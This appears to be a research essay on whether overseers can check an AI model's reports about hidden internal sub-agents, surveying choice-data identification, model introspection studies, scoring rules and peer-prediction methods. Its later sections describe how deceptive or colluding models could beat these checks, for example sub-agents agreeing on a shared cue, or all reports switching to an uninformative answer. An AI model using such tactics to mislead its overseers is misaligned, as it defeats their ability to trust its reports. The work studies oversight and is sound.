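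The assistant's choices also can't settle a claim about how much weight a part had until someone fixes a common scale for the parts' utilities, and nobody has a natural one to offer. If the assistant maximises $\sum_i w_i u_i(o)$, halving a part's weight $w_i$ and doubling its utilities $u_i$ leaves the total, and therefore the assistant's choices, unchanged. So "a weak part wanted C badly" and "a strong part slightly preferred C" can describe the same total.

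### Counting the selves of an inconsistent chooser

Economists have encountered this problem in people. Someone who chooses tea over coffee one day and coffee over tea the next doesn't have one fixed ranking, so perhaps they have two. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, describes a proposal by Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler to find the smallest set of rankings such that every observed choice is the best available option according to at least one of them. In this model, only one ranking determines each choice, whereas the members of a pool all act at once.

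The proposal gives a definite number only because it assumes that the true number is the smallest one that fits and that the chooser never makes mistakes. The second assumption is more fragile. Liang points out that if a person has one ranking but occasionally slips, it may take many rankings to explain every slip.

Liang's remedy charges a price for each extra ranking. If $k$ rankings leave at least $\varepsilon_k$ choices unexplained, the method picks the $k$ that minimises

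$$k + \lambda\,\varepsilon_k$$

where a small $\lambda$ makes rankings expensive and mistakes cheap. She proves that, with enough data and a suitable $\lambda$, the method finds the true number with a probability approaching one. For this, mistakes must be rare, the rankings must be few, and the chooser must often face decisions on which all the rankings disagree. If there are more than five rankings, for example, the error rate can't exceed 10%.

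The right $\lambda$ depends on how often the chooser errs, which the choices alone don't reveal. Liang applies the method to the milk purchases of 500 Danish households, which Crawford and Pendakur had studied. Here each "self" is a type of household. One ranking leaves 179 purchases unexplained, two leave 79, and five explain everything, but the fifth accounts for only eight purchases. The inferred number of types then follows from the error rate one assumes:

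| Assumed error rate | Inferred number of rankings |
|---|---|
| 1.6% to 3.6% | 4 |
| 3.6% to 10.6% | 3 |
| 10.6% to 20% | 2 |
| Above 20% | 1 |

The assistant is poorly suited to this method. It does A, B and C in the same situation, which fits three rankings that take turns but also fits one distribution that the software samples at random. If the software is sampling, B and C are neither errors nor the work of other selves. If we assumed that the assistant really prefers A and counted B and C as errors, its error rate would be 50%.

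Knowing the number of selves wouldn't reveal their rankings either. Liang proves that no set of three or more rankings is identifiable, meaning that however many choices an overseer observes, some other set of rankings, no larger than the first, also explains them. Suppose three selves put A, B and C first, respectively, and the A-first self ranks B above C. If it swapped B and C, it would no longer explain a choice of B over C, but the B-first self still would. Every possible choice therefore remains explained, so the overseer can never learn from the choices which order the A-first self had. Two rankings are identifiable only if each one's first option is the other's last.

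Liang also cites Ambrus and Rozen, who found that a wide class of models with several selves has no testable implications unless one limits the number of selves in advance. So if an assistant may have any number of parts, nothing it does can contradict its account of them.

Some economists have set the count aside and asked what would be good for such a chooser. Green and Hojman treat a choice as a compromise among conflicting preferences that a person holds at once, and use the balance among them to judge the person's welfare. That requires an assumption about how the preferences combine. Chambers and Hayashi (2008), in *Choice and individual welfare*, make the corresponding assumption explicit. Their example is choosing a present for a friend who picks x when offered x or y, but picks y when offered x, y or z. Under their axioms, an option's value is a weighted sum of how often the person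 chooses it in each situation. The present should be x if the two-way choice gets more weight, and y if the three-way choice does. Whoever judges the person's welfare sets the weights. Chambers and Hayashi call the result a suitable proxy for welfare and do not claim that it is the person's true preference.

### When choices do identify the members

A group's choices can sometimes reveal information about its members. Pierre-André Chiappori and Ivar Ekeland studied households where an economist sees the total purchases but not who consumed what. They found that the purchases don't identify the members' preferences without further assumptions. But suppose that the household is efficient, meaning it never passes up an arrangement that would make one member better off without making anyone else worse off, and that for each member there is at least one good that member doesn't consume. Then,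 except in special cases, the way purchases respond to prices reveals what matters for each member's welfare.

The second condition, exclusion, matters most, and a version of it would also settle whether the assistant's answer is true. Suppose the overseer somehow knows that one part cares only whether A happens, so it treats B and C alike, while the other cares only whether C happens, so it treats A and B alike. Any difference between A and B in the assistant's choices must then come from the first part, and any difference between B and C from the second. With equal weights, the only pair of parts that fits is (0.581, 0.209, 0.209) and (0.409, 0.409, 0.182). The second part dislikes C, so on this assumption the assistant's answer is false.

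In a household, exclusion can rest on common knowledge, such as that a non-smoker doesn't smoke the cigarettes. Nobody has comparable knowledge about the parts of a neural network. We might have it for a system of separate programs, if one handles only costs and another only deadlines, but then the logs are a better source than the choices. Efficiency isn't guaranteed either, because a committee whose members veto each other's proposals, as in Wentworth's pizza example, can end up with an option that all of them like less than another.

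Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini used a different kind of data, choices between menus. Suppose a diner picks a restaurant today and a dish from its menu tomorrow. If she is certain she will want fish, a menu of fish and steak is worth no more to her than a menu of fish. If she prefers the menu with both to either dish alone, she must think she might want either. If she prefers the fish-only menu to the menu with both, she apparently expects the steak to tempt her.

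They showed that such choices can determine the set of possible later preferences essentially uniquely. For this, the menus must include lotteries over dishes, and the person's preferences over menus must satisfy consistency conditions much like those of ordinary expected utility. The probability of each later preference stays open, as the weights did above, because doubling the probability and halving the intensity leaves the choices unchanged.

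An overseer could try this on the assistant by letting it choose, before a task starts, which tools it will have. An assistant that gave something up to have the tool for C removed would show something like a diner's fear of the steak. But an AI system may not meet the test's conditions, because it has to foresee its own later choices and its preferences over tool lists have to be consistent enough for the mathematics to apply. Wanting a longer list may also reflect doubt about the task rather than inner conflict, as when a traveller packs both an umbrella and sunglasses. And if a part wants C but always loses, and overruling it does the assistant no harm, the assistant has no reason to give anything up for a shorter list, so this test would miss that part too.

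### Reports about weights that choices can check

Some reports about the causes of a choice avoid these problems. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can say how heavily they weigh the attributes of an option. They invented 100 characters who each make one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, always chooses between two condos. The options differ in five attributes, which for condos include floor area and ceiling height. For each character, they drew five random weights between −100 and 100 and used them to work out which option scored higher. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 such choices per character, without showing the models the weights.

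Next, the models made 50 new choices for each character, from which the experimenters estimated the weights the models were using. These matched the intended weights well, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the smaller model. The experimenters then asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute, in separate conversations where the models couldn't look back at their choices. The stated weights had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights in use, so they accounted for about 29% and 25% of the variation.

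Common sense can't explain even that much, because the weights were random and Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. To check this, the experimenters put the same questions to the original models, whose answers correlated with the trained models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01.

Accuracy improved when Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, not far below the highest recorded for people, about 0.80. The training also helped with 100 new characters for whom the models had learned no special weights and relied on their own ideas of what the characters would want. The correlations for these characters rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

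The models add up weighted considerations and report the weights. Experimenters can check these reports because anyone can see a condo's ceiling height and change it while leaving everything else alone. They know what each term in the sum responds to, so the model's choices reveal the term's weight, at least relative to the others. The assistant's answer about C also concerns how much influence something had, but the overseer can't observe a part that wants C or vary it separately in this way. Even a perfect report of Macbeth's five weights wouldn't show whether the model contains five parts that each care about one attribute or a single part that cares about all five, since both would produce the same choices.

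Plunkett and colleagues say they didn't test whether the models' reports come from introspection. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices may have taught a model to describe Macbeth correctly as a side effect. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make a related distinction between stored self-knowledge and monitoring a decision while it happens. The assistant's answer is about one occasion, and a model with only stored knowledge could describe its usual weights correctly but still be wrong about an occasion when something else swayed it.

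*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* addresses this problem with a similar design. It trains models on random preferences, asks them for their preference weights in a fresh context, and compares the stated weights with those their choices imply, whether or not the implied weights match the intended ones. It also claims to measure whether a report is grounded in the decision process without inspecting the model's output. This method is one way to get past the limits of behavioural evidence, though so far only in a narrow training setting.

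Reports seem less reliable when models have had no special training. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) compares the attribute a model names as decisive with the one its choices reveal. In a test with six attributes, the model's past choices predicted its new choices fairly well, but the attributes it named only partly matched the ones driving those choices. An overseer with both kinds of evidence would do better to rely on the choices.

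Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, extend the approach to behaviour that nobody planted. Their system finds odd responses to ordinary prompts, then edits the prompts to see which parts affect the response. Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigators renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30. If Gemma had blamed the names, this result would have confirmed its explanation. Karvonen and colleagues also found that models can learn to predict how such edits will change their own answers, including for kinds of prompts that weren't in the training data. But these explanations refer to parts of the prompt, which an overseer can edit, and an overseer can't edit a sub-agent in the same way.

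### Forecasts a model makes about itself

Models' forecasts of their own answers have become the main evidence on whether they have privileged access. In *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), a model reads a prompt and must predict a property of the answer it would give, such as its second character or whether it would be an even number. The model is not allowed to write out any reasoning first. The experimenters then run the prompt separately and compare the actual answer with the prediction.

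Untrained models did no better than someone who always guesses the most common answer. After fine-tuning on examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of prompts rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. To see whether this reflected privileged access, the experimenters trained other models on the same number of examples of the same behaviour:

| Model whose behaviour is in question | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
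|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

General ability can't explain the gap, because each model predicted itself better than the other model did. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without asking it for any predictions. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

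They suggest that the model simulates itself by working out internally what it would say and then reading off the second character. That would explain why the models failed at longer tasks, such as predicting the name of the main character in a story they would write. It would also mean that a model can forecast its choice well without knowing the reasons for it. An assistant could predict that it will do A by running through the decision and getting A, without learning anything about a part that wanted C. The models' advantage at predicting themselves disappeared when the question was whether they would change an answer after a hint or an "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

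Later work has mostly weakened the case for privileged access. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) argue that a model may predict itself well because nothing else resembles it so closely. They tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random seed used for training. A model's statements about grammar matched the probabilities of one of these nearly identical models about as well as its own. The models weren't trained to predict themselves, so the result doesn't directly contradict Binder's. Lindsey reads the two results together as evidence that models do predict themselves better, because each has access to its own learned concepts, but not as evidence that they are aware of their own processing.

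*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that models have little self-knowledge. When models saw the exact questions in an evaluation and predicted how they would behave on it, their predictions correlated with the results at only 0.24 on average. When they were given a record of their past behaviour instead, the correlation was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for an outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, using the same record. An overseer with good records might therefore learn more by giving them to another model than by asking the assistant.

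*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides evidence to the contrary. It measures how much an explanation of a model's answer helps other models predict what that model will do in related cases. A model's own explanations helped more than those from models in other families, even when those models were stronger. Song's objection could still apply, because models from other families are also less similar to the model being explained. Still, the result suggests that asking a model to explain itself is worthwhile.

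### Choices in situations nobody has observed

Checking a forecast requires running the situation, and the overseer often can't. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much past behaviour can establish about such cases. They make generous assumptions: the agent acts on a model of cause and effect, it picks whatever that model implies is best by a standard the observer knows, and its beliefs about what its decisions lead to are correct in the environment where the observer watches it. They call this last condition grounding. (It has nothing to do with a grounded report.)

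Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here X and Y, for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. The observer knows exactly how often each treatment goes with each combination of blood pressure and recovery. A hospital wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one value. Two causal models fit all the observations. In the first, X would help 20% of these patients and Y would help 80%, while in the second, X would help 80% and Y would help 40%. The AI will choose Y if it has learned the first model and X if it has learned the second, but the observer can't tell from its past behavior which it has learned.

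Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision after a change like this. The condition is easier to satisfy if the new value was already common in the old environment, and observations from several environments also help. If the AI knows that something has changed but the observer doesn't know how it changed, the observer can't rule out any decision.

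These results apply to an agent with one known goal. The paper also considers an agent that picked up a somewhat different goal in training. The observer can still draw conclusions if the two goals are known to be closely related, but not if nothing is known about how they relate. An assistant with a hidden part that wants C could easily fall into the second case, so an observer can probably learn less about sub-agents than the theorems allow.

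Suppose the medical AI says that it means to be fair, in the sense that it would expect the same result for a patient if that patient had belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that its behaviour cannot confirm or refute this, however long anyone watches, because the record always fits some causal model on which the AI is fair and others on which it is very unfair. Its behaviour does put limits on what it could believe about harm. The assistant's remark about C resembles the claim about fairness, because it concerns what would have happened if one part had counted for more, and the overseer has only ever seen the parts act together.

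## When truthful reports can be rewarded without a direct check

Since choices can't settle whether a part of the assistant wanted C, the overseer might try to reward answers so that telling the truth is the best way to earn the most reward. With a language model, the reward is usually a number that trainers use to make high-scoring answers more likely. Rewards designed this way work well for forecasts, because the overseer eventually finds out whether a forecast was right.

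### Paying for forecasts

Suppose the assistant believes that it would choose B with probability 0.6 if A were unavailable. The overseer asks for this probability, then removes A and watches. Let $y$ be 1 if the assistant chooses B and 0 if it doesn't, and let a stated probability $q$ earn

$$S(q,y) = 1-(q-y)^2$$

This is the Brier score, introduced in 1950 to grade weather forecasts. If the forecaster's real probability that the assistant chooses B is 0.6, stating 0.6 earns 0.84 if the assistant chooses B and 0.64 if it doesn't, which averages 0.76. Stating 0.9 earns 0.99 or 0.19, which averages 0.67. In general, if the forecaster's real probability is $p$, stating $q$ instead lowers the average payment by $(q-p)^2$. A proper scoring rule is a payment rule under which stating one's real probability gives the highest expected payment.

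Plausible rules can fail this test. If the payment were $1-|q-y|$, the assistant would average 0.52 by reporting 0.6 and 0.60 by reporting 1, so it would exaggerate. Another proper rule, the logarithmic rule, pays the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

These calculations assume that the forecaster can't influence the outcome. An assistant forecasting its own choice could give B a probability of 1, then choose B and earn the full reward. The overseer therefore has to test a separate run that has no access to the forecast, as Binder and colleagues did when they compared models' predictions with the models' answers.

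Leonard Savage extended this approach from probabilities to averages in 1971. For example, a penalty equal to the squared error makes it best to report the mean of whatever one is uncertain about. But some properties of a belief have no payment rule of their own, including variance, which measures how spread out the possible outcomes are. Suppose one forecaster is sure that $y$ will be 0 and another is sure it will be 1. Both have a variance of 0, so a working rule would have to make 0 the best report for each. A third forecaster who thinks the outcomes equally likely expects, from any report, the average of what the other two expect. So 0 would be best for the third as well, though the true variance is 0.25. Lambert and colleagues found that one can elicit the variance by asking for the mean too. *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction* (Zhang and Chen, 2014) uses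 this example to show why it can help to ask for more than one wants to know. An overseer who asks "How divided were you?" may similarly have to ask for the figures used to work out the answer.

*Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) points out that many scoring rules also require that the forecaster care only about the average payment, or that its attitude to risk be known. Edi Karni's 2009 mechanism avoids this by rewarding the forecaster with chances of winning a single prize. The forecaster states a probability $q$ for an event, and a computer draws a random number $r$ between 0 and 1. If $r$ is below $q$, the forecaster wins the prize if the event happens. Otherwise it gets a lottery ticket that wins the prize with probability $r$. A forecaster whose real probability is 0.6 prefers the ticket exactly when $r$ is above 0.6, so stating 0.6 gets it the option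 it prefers on every draw. If it stated 0.9 and the draw was 0.8, it would have a 60% chance of the prize instead of the ticket's 80%. The mechanism requires only that the forecaster prefer a better chance of the prize to a worse one.

The overseer doesn't have to check every forecast. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* describes a scheme for language-model agents in which a platform checks each outcome with a small probability $\epsilon$ and divides the score by $\epsilon$ when it does. If the platform checks 1% of outcomes, a checked forecast earns 100 times the usual score, so the average score stays the same. The platform draws which outcomes to check after the agent reports, so the agent can't limit its honesty to the forecasts that will be checked. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which agents may overstate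 their ability in order to get a better grade, and includes mechanisms for noisy checks.

Even a rare or noisy check needs an outcome to compare the report with. If the overseer asked for the probability that a part of the assistant wanted C, no later event would reveal whether it did. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also distinguishes scoring rules, which take the true outcome as an input, from the problem of getting a system to report what it believes about facts its trainers can't observe.

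### Why payment alone can't separate two assistants

In the earlier example, two assistants make the same choices, but only one has a part that wanted C and lost. Let $\theta$ be 1 for the assistant with that part and 0 for the other. The overseer asks about the part, receives a report $r$, and gives a reward $h(r,x)$, where $x$ is everything else the reward may depend on, such as test results or reports from other systems.

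Suppose that $x$ has the same distribution for both assistants. Then for every possible report,

$$\sum_x P(x\mid\theta=1)\,h(r,x) \;=\; \sum_x P(x\mid\theta=0)\,h(r,x)$$

Each side is the average payment that one assistant expects from $r$. Since the two sides are equal for every $r$, any report that is best for one assistant is best for the other. If admitting to the part earns 3 on average and denying it earns 5, both assistants will deny it. If the overseer raises the average payment for admitting it from 3 to 6, both will admit to it, including the one without the part.

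If both payments are 5, lying pays as much as telling the truth, so the payments give no reason to do either. Waggoner and Chen (2013) note in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* that a constant payment always makes honesty one of the best replies, but only in the weak sense that no other reply pays more.

Zhang and Chen prove a general version for a group of agents who each hold a private signal, a piece of information that only they have. If two of an agent's possible signals lead it to the same expectations about the others' signals, no payment scheme can make the truthful answer more rewarding than every untruthful one. Each possible signal must therefore give its holder different expectations about the others' signals, a condition they call stochastic relevance. The result holds even if whoever designs the payments knows all the probabilities. It also covers questioning over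 several rounds, because an agent's plan for answering all of them can be treated as a single report, so a longer cross-examination doesn't help unless it brings in new evidence.

The argument has four premises, and an overseer could try to escape through any of them.

A verifier could look for a signal that depends on the fact being reported. Activations might provide one, as might an intervention that strengthens the supposed sub-agent. Other parts of the system might also contain information about the fact, which peer prediction would rely on.

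The overseer could also reward reports with something that the two assistants value differently. In a Vickrey auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, and people reveal what an object is worth to them because they care about getting it. The overseer might offer future opportunities to do C, hoping that only an assistant with a part that wants C would give something up for them. But accepting the offer is itself a choice, so choice-equivalent assistants will respond alike if the overseer can observe what they do with it.

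The premise that the reporter only maximises its reward may also be false. If the reward is the same whatever it reports, an assistant that slightly prefers honesty will tell the truth, but it does so because of that preference, and the overseer needs a reason other than the reward to believe the preference exists.

Finally, the reporter's incentives depend on what it believes about the signals. An overseer could claim to have a scanner that detects outvoted sub-agents, and an assistant that believed this might admit to having them. The bluff would fail if the assistant knew how well such tools work, and an overseer that relies on deception may have more trouble questioning the assistant later.

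None of this helps if the assistant doesn't know whether a part of it wanted C, because a reward can't get it to report information it doesn't have.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction rewards a report for how well it predicts other reports, so it doesn't need a known right answer. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the method in 2005 for settings such as product reviews. Nobody can check whether a customer had a bad meal, but other customers' experiences are evidence about it.

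Suppose two parts of the assistant each receive a noisy signal about whether a third part wanted C, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. The probability that one part's signal is 1 is 0.8 if the other's is 1 and 0.4 if the other's is 0. The overseer knows these probabilities. When a part reports 1, the overseer forecasts an 80% chance that its peer will also report 1, and when the part reports 0, the overseer lowers that forecast to 40%. It then rewards the part with the forecast's logarithmic score, measured against the peer's actual report.

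If the peer is honest, a part whose signal is 1 expects the following payments from telling the truth and from lying:

$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 \approx -0.50, \qquad 0.8\ln 0.4 + 0.2\ln 0.6 \approx -0.84$$

The same calculation for a signal of 0 completes the picture:

| Signal | Expected payment for the truth | Expected payment for a lie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.84 |
| 0 | −0.67 | −1.05 |

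A lie makes the overseer's forecast of the peer's report less accurate, which lowers the liar's reward. Honesty by both parts is therefore an equilibrium, meaning neither gains by changing its behaviour alone.

The advantage of honesty depends on how far the signals shift the forecast. If the two probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49 instead of 0.8 and 0.4, honesty would still score best, but by less than 0.001. If they were equal, it would have no advantage. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which tests language-model tools for economic research, describes a peer-prediction scheme for grading that had this flaw. An automated reviewer rejected it because a constant report does at least as well as an honest one when the score doesn't depend on the reporter's own signal.

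The two parts can also do better by ignoring their signals. If both always say 1, each earns $\ln 0.8$, or about −0.22. Honest parts average −0.56, since the probabilities above imply that two-thirds of signals are 1. Even always saying 0 earns slightly more than honesty, at −0.51. Both strategies are also equilibria, because a part earns less if it deviates alone.

Other payment rules share this problem. Waggoner and Chen prove that every mechanism with a finite set of possible reports has an equilibrium in which nobody's report reveals anything. They mention two common responses, which are to check a few answers or to occasionally include a trusted participant who always answers well, perhaps in one game out of a thousand. For questions about sub-agents, the overseer would first have to find a part it could trust.

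### The Bayesian truth serum

In the worked case, the overseer had to know the numbers 0.8 and 0.4. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) gets such information from the respondents. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how common every possible answer will be. Respondents score higher if their answer is more common than the group collectively predicted, and they receive a separate score for the accuracy of their predictions.

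Suppose a large group has the same signals as the two parts above. Someone with the signal 1 expects 80% of the group to say 1. They also expect that 80% to predict a share of 80%, while the remaining 20%, whose signal is 0, predict 40%. The average prediction they expect is therefore 72%, so the answer 1 should prove more common than predicted. Someone with the signal 0 expects 60% to say 0 against an average prediction of 44%, so for them 0 is the better answer. (Prelec's formula uses logarithms and a geometric average, but the idea is the same.)

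The truth serum needs a large group whose members share the same starting beliefs and draw their signals independently from the same source. Members with the same signal should also have the same expectations. These conditions are demanding for sub-agents, which presumably exist because they differ. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the truth-serum score as a training reward for a language model, aiming to reduce its tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It also assumes independent signals.

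### When reporters can check one another

Zhang and Chen also show that if stochastic relevance holds and the overseer knows all the probabilities, a generalised form of peer prediction makes honesty an equilibrium in which any lie lowers the liar's expected payment. Their impossibility result therefore cannot be made stronger for questions that ask agents for their signals.

Zhang and Chen also give a mechanism that works without the probabilities if there are at least three agents. Each agent reports its signal, and a neighbour who sees the report forecasts the remaining agents' signals. The reporter's payment depends on how accurate that forecast is, so a false report lowers the payment by misleading the neighbour. This needs a slightly stronger condition than stochastic relevance, because the report has to give the neighbour information that the neighbour's own signal doesn't. Zhang and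 Chen expect stochastic relevance to hold in most real situations.

Rewarding a part by comparing its report with other parts' reports may fail in the case the overseer cares about. Waggoner and Chen prove that no payment formula can make honesty strictly best in every situation unless the formula depends on what the participants know. They consider one participant who is much better informed than everyone else. The others can't distinguish some things that this expert can, so their answers provide no basis for rewarding the expert for distinguishing them. A part that wanted C and lost could be such an expert. If it alone knows what it wanted, the other parts will say the same things whether or not it tells the truth.

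Rewarding agreement alone does worse. Waggoner and Chen show that it can elicit common knowledge, meaning what everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. They also give an example in which it fails to elicit even that, and the example is easy to adapt to sub-agents. Two parts report whether a third part wanted C, and each earns a point if their reports agree. There is a 40% chance that the third part didn't want C, a 35% chance that it wanted C quietly and a 25% chance that it wanted C loudly. The first part can always tell whether the third wanted C, but not how loudly. The second notices only loud wants.

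When the second part notices nothing, it thinks "no" is the more likely answer, by 53% to 47%, and says "no". The first part works this out, so even when it knows that the third part wanted C, it expects the second part to say "no" 58% of the time and says "no" as well. The second part then does best by always saying "no". As a result, even when the third part wanted C loudly and both of the others know it, both say "no".

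Sub-agents may also know far more than a yes-or-no answer about C can convey. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) notes that many peer-prediction schemes ask agents to report all their private information, and that the schemes' guarantees can fail when agents know more than their reports cover. It adds that rewarding agreement can encourage people to hide what they know if they expect to be in the minority. A sub-agent that lost a vote has good reason to expect this.

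### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models that may try to deceive. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without seeing any other answer and then after reading one. If $A_s$ is the answer the expert reads and $A_t$ the one it predicts, the author of $A_s$ earns

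$$\log P(A_t\mid A_s)-\log P(A_t)$$

An answer earns a positive score if it makes the other answer easier to predict. The expert doesn't need to know which answer is correct.

In their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects and scored the answers without using the correct ones. Four copies of Llama 3.1 8B answered, one with instructions to deceive, and the expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about 60 times smaller. They first fine-tuned an 8B model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Then they trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on a 7B judge's direct verdicts.

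Peer prediction worked better when the participants were much more capable than the expert. A model that judged answers directly did worse than chance at telling honest answers from deceptive ones when the deceptive participants were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a capable expert can often work out the answer alone, while a weak one has to rely on what it reads, so an honest answer helps it more and a deceptive one misleads it more.

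The results varied with the choice of expert. An honest copy of a model outscored a deceptive copy on 80% of questions when SmolLM-360M was the expert and Qwen2.5-3B answered, but on 44% when Qwen2.5-3B was the expert and Qwen2.5-7B answered. In another test, the correlation between scores and correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5B expert and −0.16 with a 7B expert. Qiu and colleagues explain that such correlations are bound to look small when one variable can only be right or wrong, but that doesn't account for the negative sign.

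The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A worked proof helps a reader predict other people's proofs, but a bare fact may not help with anything else, and a report that some part wanted C looks more like a bare fact.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher average reward, if participants and experts share the same starting beliefs. They also prove that approximately the same guarantee holds without this condition if the pool of participants and experts is large and varied.

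The guarantee against empty agreement depends on experts that adjust to the participants. In the worked case with signals of 0 and 1, honest parts would score about 0.08 on average. If both always reported 1 and the expert's predictions still assumed honest reports, they would score 0.18. An expert that had adjusted to this pattern would predict 1 with or without the other report, and the parts would score zero. The theorem covers this by rewarding experts for accurate forecasts, but the experiments used fixed experts.

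Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems don't deal with collusion, and in their experiments honesty sometimes lost its advantage when several participants were deceptive. With Mistral-7B as the expert and four participants, deception scored higher than honesty once two or more were deceptive. With the smaller SmolLM-360M, honesty kept its advantage when two were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were. In both cases, the participants deceived because they were instructed to, and none was trying to find the lie that would score highest.

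### Peer Elicitation Games

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to answer questions and three others to label each answer correct or incorrect. The labellers' rewards are calculated from tables that count how often each pair of labellers gave each combination of labels. Under this rule, a labeller that always gives the same label earns no reward.

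Suppose that two labellers see ten answers. They both say "correct" four times and both say "incorrect" four times, and they disagree once in each direction. The determinant of a two-by-two table is the product of one diagonal minus the product of the other:

$$\det\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\1&4\end{pmatrix}=15,\qquad \det\begin{pmatrix}5&5\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=0,\qquad \det\begin{pmatrix}1&4\\4&1\end{pmatrix}=-15$$

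The second table shows the result if the first labeller says "correct" every time, and the third shows the result if it reverses every label. The mechanism splits the questions into two batches and multiplies the determinants of the two batches' tables. If both batches look alike, honesty earns 225 and a constant answer earns 0, but reversing every label also earns 225.

No amount of data on agreement alone can distinguish an honest group from one that reverses every answer, because the two look the same except that "yes" and "no" are swapped. Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, resolve a similar ambiguity with one extra bit of information, whether "yes" is true more than half the time. An overseer could know whether most of a journal's findings replicate, but it would be harder to know whether most suspected sub-agents are real.

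Chen and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks. Their scores are for the majority vote of the labellers:

| Benchmark | Best other method | Peer Elicitation Games |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.1% | 22.5% |

The gains on ARC-Challenge and MMLU are substantial, but on GPQA even the better score is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The individual labellers also became more alike. On ARC-Challenge, their scores began at 57%, 60% and 83% and all finished between 85% and 86%. This is good for answering science questions, where the best labeller was usually right, but would be less useful if the overseer wanted to hear from a part that disagreed with the others.

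The proof that honesty is the best strategy assumes that the questions are similar in kind, that each labeller treats them all the same way, and that the labellers' errors are independent given the right answer. Chen and colleagues defend the last assumption on the grounds that the models run separately, but separate models can still make the same mistakes, for instance because they learned from the same web pages. The results on learning also assume that each labeller starts close to truthful reporting and stays there. An overseer can't assume this about a reporter with reasons to mislead. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to factual question answering.

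### Paying the parts of one system

If the overseer questions several parts of the assistant about one another and rewards them by one of these methods, the most doubtful assumption is independence. Parts of one network share much of their training and usually read the same text. If that text suggests inner conflict, they may all report that a part wanted C, since that makes a plausible story.

Sub-agents can score higher by answering from a shared cue than by answering truthfully. Suppose the overseer asks about ten episodes, and five of the questions happen to contain the word "conflict". Two sub-agents could say "yes" to those five and "no" to the rest. Their table would then have a 5 in each cell where they agree and zeros elsewhere, giving a determinant of 25. Honest but imperfect labellers got 15 in the example above. Liu and colleagues assume this does not happen, and note that if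 agents can coordinate on such "side information", no mechanism can elicit truthful predictions without the right answers. Sub-agents with a common context normally have such information.

The overseer may be able to discount cues that it can identify. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) addresses the same problem among human workers, who may agree because they all copied their answers from a chatbot. It takes samples of the chatbot's answers into account when scoring the workers, so that copying isn't mistaken for independent knowledge. An overseer could similarly have an unrelated model predict what the assistant's parts will say, and reward only agreement that the prediction doesn't explain. This would remove the effect of common idioms, but not of habits specific to the assistant's training.

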